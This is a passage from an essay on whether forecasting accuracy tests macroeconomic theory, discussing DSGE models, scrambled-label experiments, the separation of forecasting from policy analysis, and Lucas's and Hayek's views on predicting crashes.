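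The measures disagree because the ones on which the wrong labels did best count only the size of the errors, over a single period that includes the financial crisis. The correctly labelled model kept forecasting a strong recovery that didn't come, so a version that forecast weaker growth for any reason, however implausible, would beat it. Minford's results also suggest that a comparison over 51 quarters is noisy. On the fit to the estimation data, the correct labels beat all 5,039 others. That is some evidence that the theory has content, although 19 percent of the wrong versions came within 10 percent of the correct one, and the penalty favours the correct labels because economists chose it with them in mind.

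Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a model like Fair's. McDonald and Shalizi say that, for all they know, the alternatives to DSGE models have the same flaws, and they invite supporters or critics of those alternatives to check. Until somebody does, the results from scrambled data are evidence against reading much into a DSGE model's forecasts, but not evidence for its rivals.

Chatelain and Ralf attribute the decent forecasts of DSGE models to the persistence that modellers add to make them fit, and say that past values sometimes account for up to 99 percent of the forecasting performance. In McDonald and Shalizi's estimates, four of the model's seven shocks carry over by 95 percent or more from one quarter to the next. Wickens (2012), in *How Useful are DSGE Macroeconomic Models for Forecasting?*, shows algebraically that a DSGE model becomes a backward-looking statistical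 model once an economist has solved it and supplied a rule for its outside variables. In a basic New Keynesian model, the best inflation forecast follows one of two rules that a forecaster could use without any theory. Depending on how strongly the central bank reacts, the forecast is either the bank's target or the target plus a fixed share of last period's deviation from it.

Two findings suggest that persistence doesn't fully explain the models' forecasting success. Fair found that DSGE forecasts contained information about GDP that its own past values lacked. More recently, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on data simulated from a DSGE model and used it to forecast the real US economy from 2017 to 2025. The paper concludes that the network had learned economic relationships that carry over to real data. But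 the network did better on hours worked, inflation and interest rates, which are fairly easy to forecast from last quarter's figures alone, than on the growth of output, consumption and investment. Training a second network on simulations with the labels switched would show how much the economics contributed.

### Forecasting is not policy analysis

A falling barometer predicts rain, but holding its needle up would not prevent the rain. Similarly, a statistical model of the economy, such as an autoregression, may forecast unemployment well but contain no information about how a tax cut would affect it.

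A model can also forecast badly while being right about the effect of a policy. Suppose growth averages 3 percent a year without stimulus, a stimulus of 1 percent of GDP adds half a point, and a model has both numbers right. Average growth without stimulus then falls to 2 percent, perhaps because the population is ageing, and nobody notices at first. With a stimulus of 1 percent of GDP every year, the model keeps forecasting 3.5 percent while actual growth is 2.5 percent. The rule "same as last year" is wrong once and then right, so it has the better forecast record. But the model still correctly predicts that doubling the stimulus would add another half point, which the rule can't do.

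Shifts in the average are common. Wickens cites work by the econometrician David Hendry and several co-authors, who found that the most useful way to improve forecasts is to correct them for these shifts. This amounts to the add-factoring that operators of the old Keynesian models used. It improves the forecast without changing the theory, so the better forecast is not evidence for the theory.

However, a shift does not always excuse a DSGE model's bad forecasts. Hendry and Grayham Mizon argued in 2014 that these models are intrinsically unable to handle unexpected shifts. People with rational expectations are supposed to know the averages. If an average moves without their noticing, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction for a while, which the theory rules out. So a modeller who blames bad forecasts on a shift also has to explain why the people in the model noticed it when the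 modeller did not.

McDonald and Shalizi grant that a good forecasting model may be useless for policy, but argue that a model with the right causal structure should also forecast well. This holds only if the model is also right about everything else the forecast depends on. Wickens answers that a forecast tests the theory together with an assumed path for outside variables, such as productivity or government purchases, which the theory does not explain. A bad forecast may therefore lead economists to reject a theory that is not at fault. Hagen's defenders could make the same argument about price controls in 1946.

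A correct theory can forecast badly when its model is approximated. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) used a DSGE model to generate artificial data, then forecast the data with a simplified version of the same model that used the usual straight-line approximations near normal conditions. Far from normal conditions, the simplified version had an error of 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a small neural network with no economics in it. The original model was correct by construction because it had generated the data, so the approximation caused the worse forecasts.

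The same experiment supports the case for theory when policy changes. Statistical models trained on data from ordinary conditions failed under a policy regime they had not seen, with errors of 0.69 for a simple linear model and 2.91 for a transformer. When the training data included simulations of other regimes, the errors fell to 0.02 and 0.30. Real history contains few regime changes, so only a theory can supply such simulations. But they helped here because they came from the theory that governed the artificial economy. With a wrong theory, the statistical models would have learned the wrong response.

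Central banks typically use one model for both forecasting and policy analysis, which Giacomini describes as a trade-off between accurate forecasts and theoretical coherence. Blanchard has argued that economists should instead build separate classes of models for the two purposes. If economists accept that, they can no longer cite the forecasting models' record for or against the theory in the policy models, and they need another way to check the policy models. *Economic World Model* (2026), which presents a simulated economy of this newer sort, scores its forecasts against observed data but judges its policy experiments by whether the responses show coherent economic mechanisms. Coherence is a weak test, since the Keynesian and neoclassical accounts of wartime output are both coherent.

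The better check, following Friedman's criterion, is to compare the predicted effect of a policy change with its estimated effect. Friedman wanted theories to predict what happens when circumstances change, and a forecast that growth next year will be like growth this year doesn't do that. By that standard, the Phillips curve's collapse in the 1970s and the recession during Volcker's disinflation are better evidence than a long table of quarterly errors, even though there are few such episodes and each has several explanations.

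### If the theory implies that crashes are unforecastable

In 2009, when people asked why economists had not foreseen the financial crisis, Robert Lucas replied that no model would ever forecast a sudden fall in asset prices. If shares trade at 100 and a reliable model forecasts 80 next week, everybody who believes it sells now, and the price falls to about 80 today. Traders with rational expectations therefore bring forward any crash they can foresee, leaving only crashes that nobody could foresee. On this view, the theory implied that economists would fail to predict the crash of 2008.

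Friedrich Hayek thought that economists can never predict particular events but can predict patterns, the general features of what will happen in given conditions. Giocoli (2016), in *Truth or precision?*, starts from this view and finds "no excuse" for economists, because they missed the pattern as well. In 2009, 49 of 77 countries were in recession. By September 2008, after Bear Stearns had collapsed, the average forecast of professional economists had predicted none of these recessions. Between 1989 and 1998, forecasters predicted two of 60 recessions a year in advance.

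These were surveys of professional forecasters, most of whom do not rely on DSGE models, so they provide little evidence about rational expectations in particular. Wickens's more relevant comparison found that DSGE models, statistical models and official forecasts all missed the recession that began in 2007 and remained inaccurate after everyone knew it had begun.

Lucas's argument does not cover that second failure, because it applies only to things people can trade today, such as shares. Nobody can sell next year's output before it falls, and output moves slowly, so simple autoregressions forecast it fairly well. Once asset prices had collapsed, a good model should have been able to forecast much of the damage to jobs and production.

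The claim can be tested on asset prices, because unpredictability is a demanding prediction. Economists can use surveys to check whether people's forecast errors are unpredictable, or look for a trading rule that keeps beating the market. If some shares reliably earn more, though, its defenders can still say that the extra return is a reward for risk. To avoid arguing in a circle, they need a separate measure of the risk, just as Volcker's defenders needed separate evidence that people doubted him.

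Economists can also test a theory by the kind of pattern Hayek described. A geologist cannot give the date of the next earthquake but can say which towns are on a fault. Similarly, a theory could imply that crises are more likely where banks borrow overnight to make thirty-year loans, and economists could check this across many countries without predicting the date of any crisis. The standard DSGE models of 2007 had no banks, so they implied nothing of the kind, and the impossibility of forecasting crashes does not excuse that gap. Models of animal spirits need the same scrutiny, because their builders cannot predict when moods will change either. In De Grauwe's model, however, slumps follow long spells in which optimistic forecasts kept coming true, and economists could look for that pattern.
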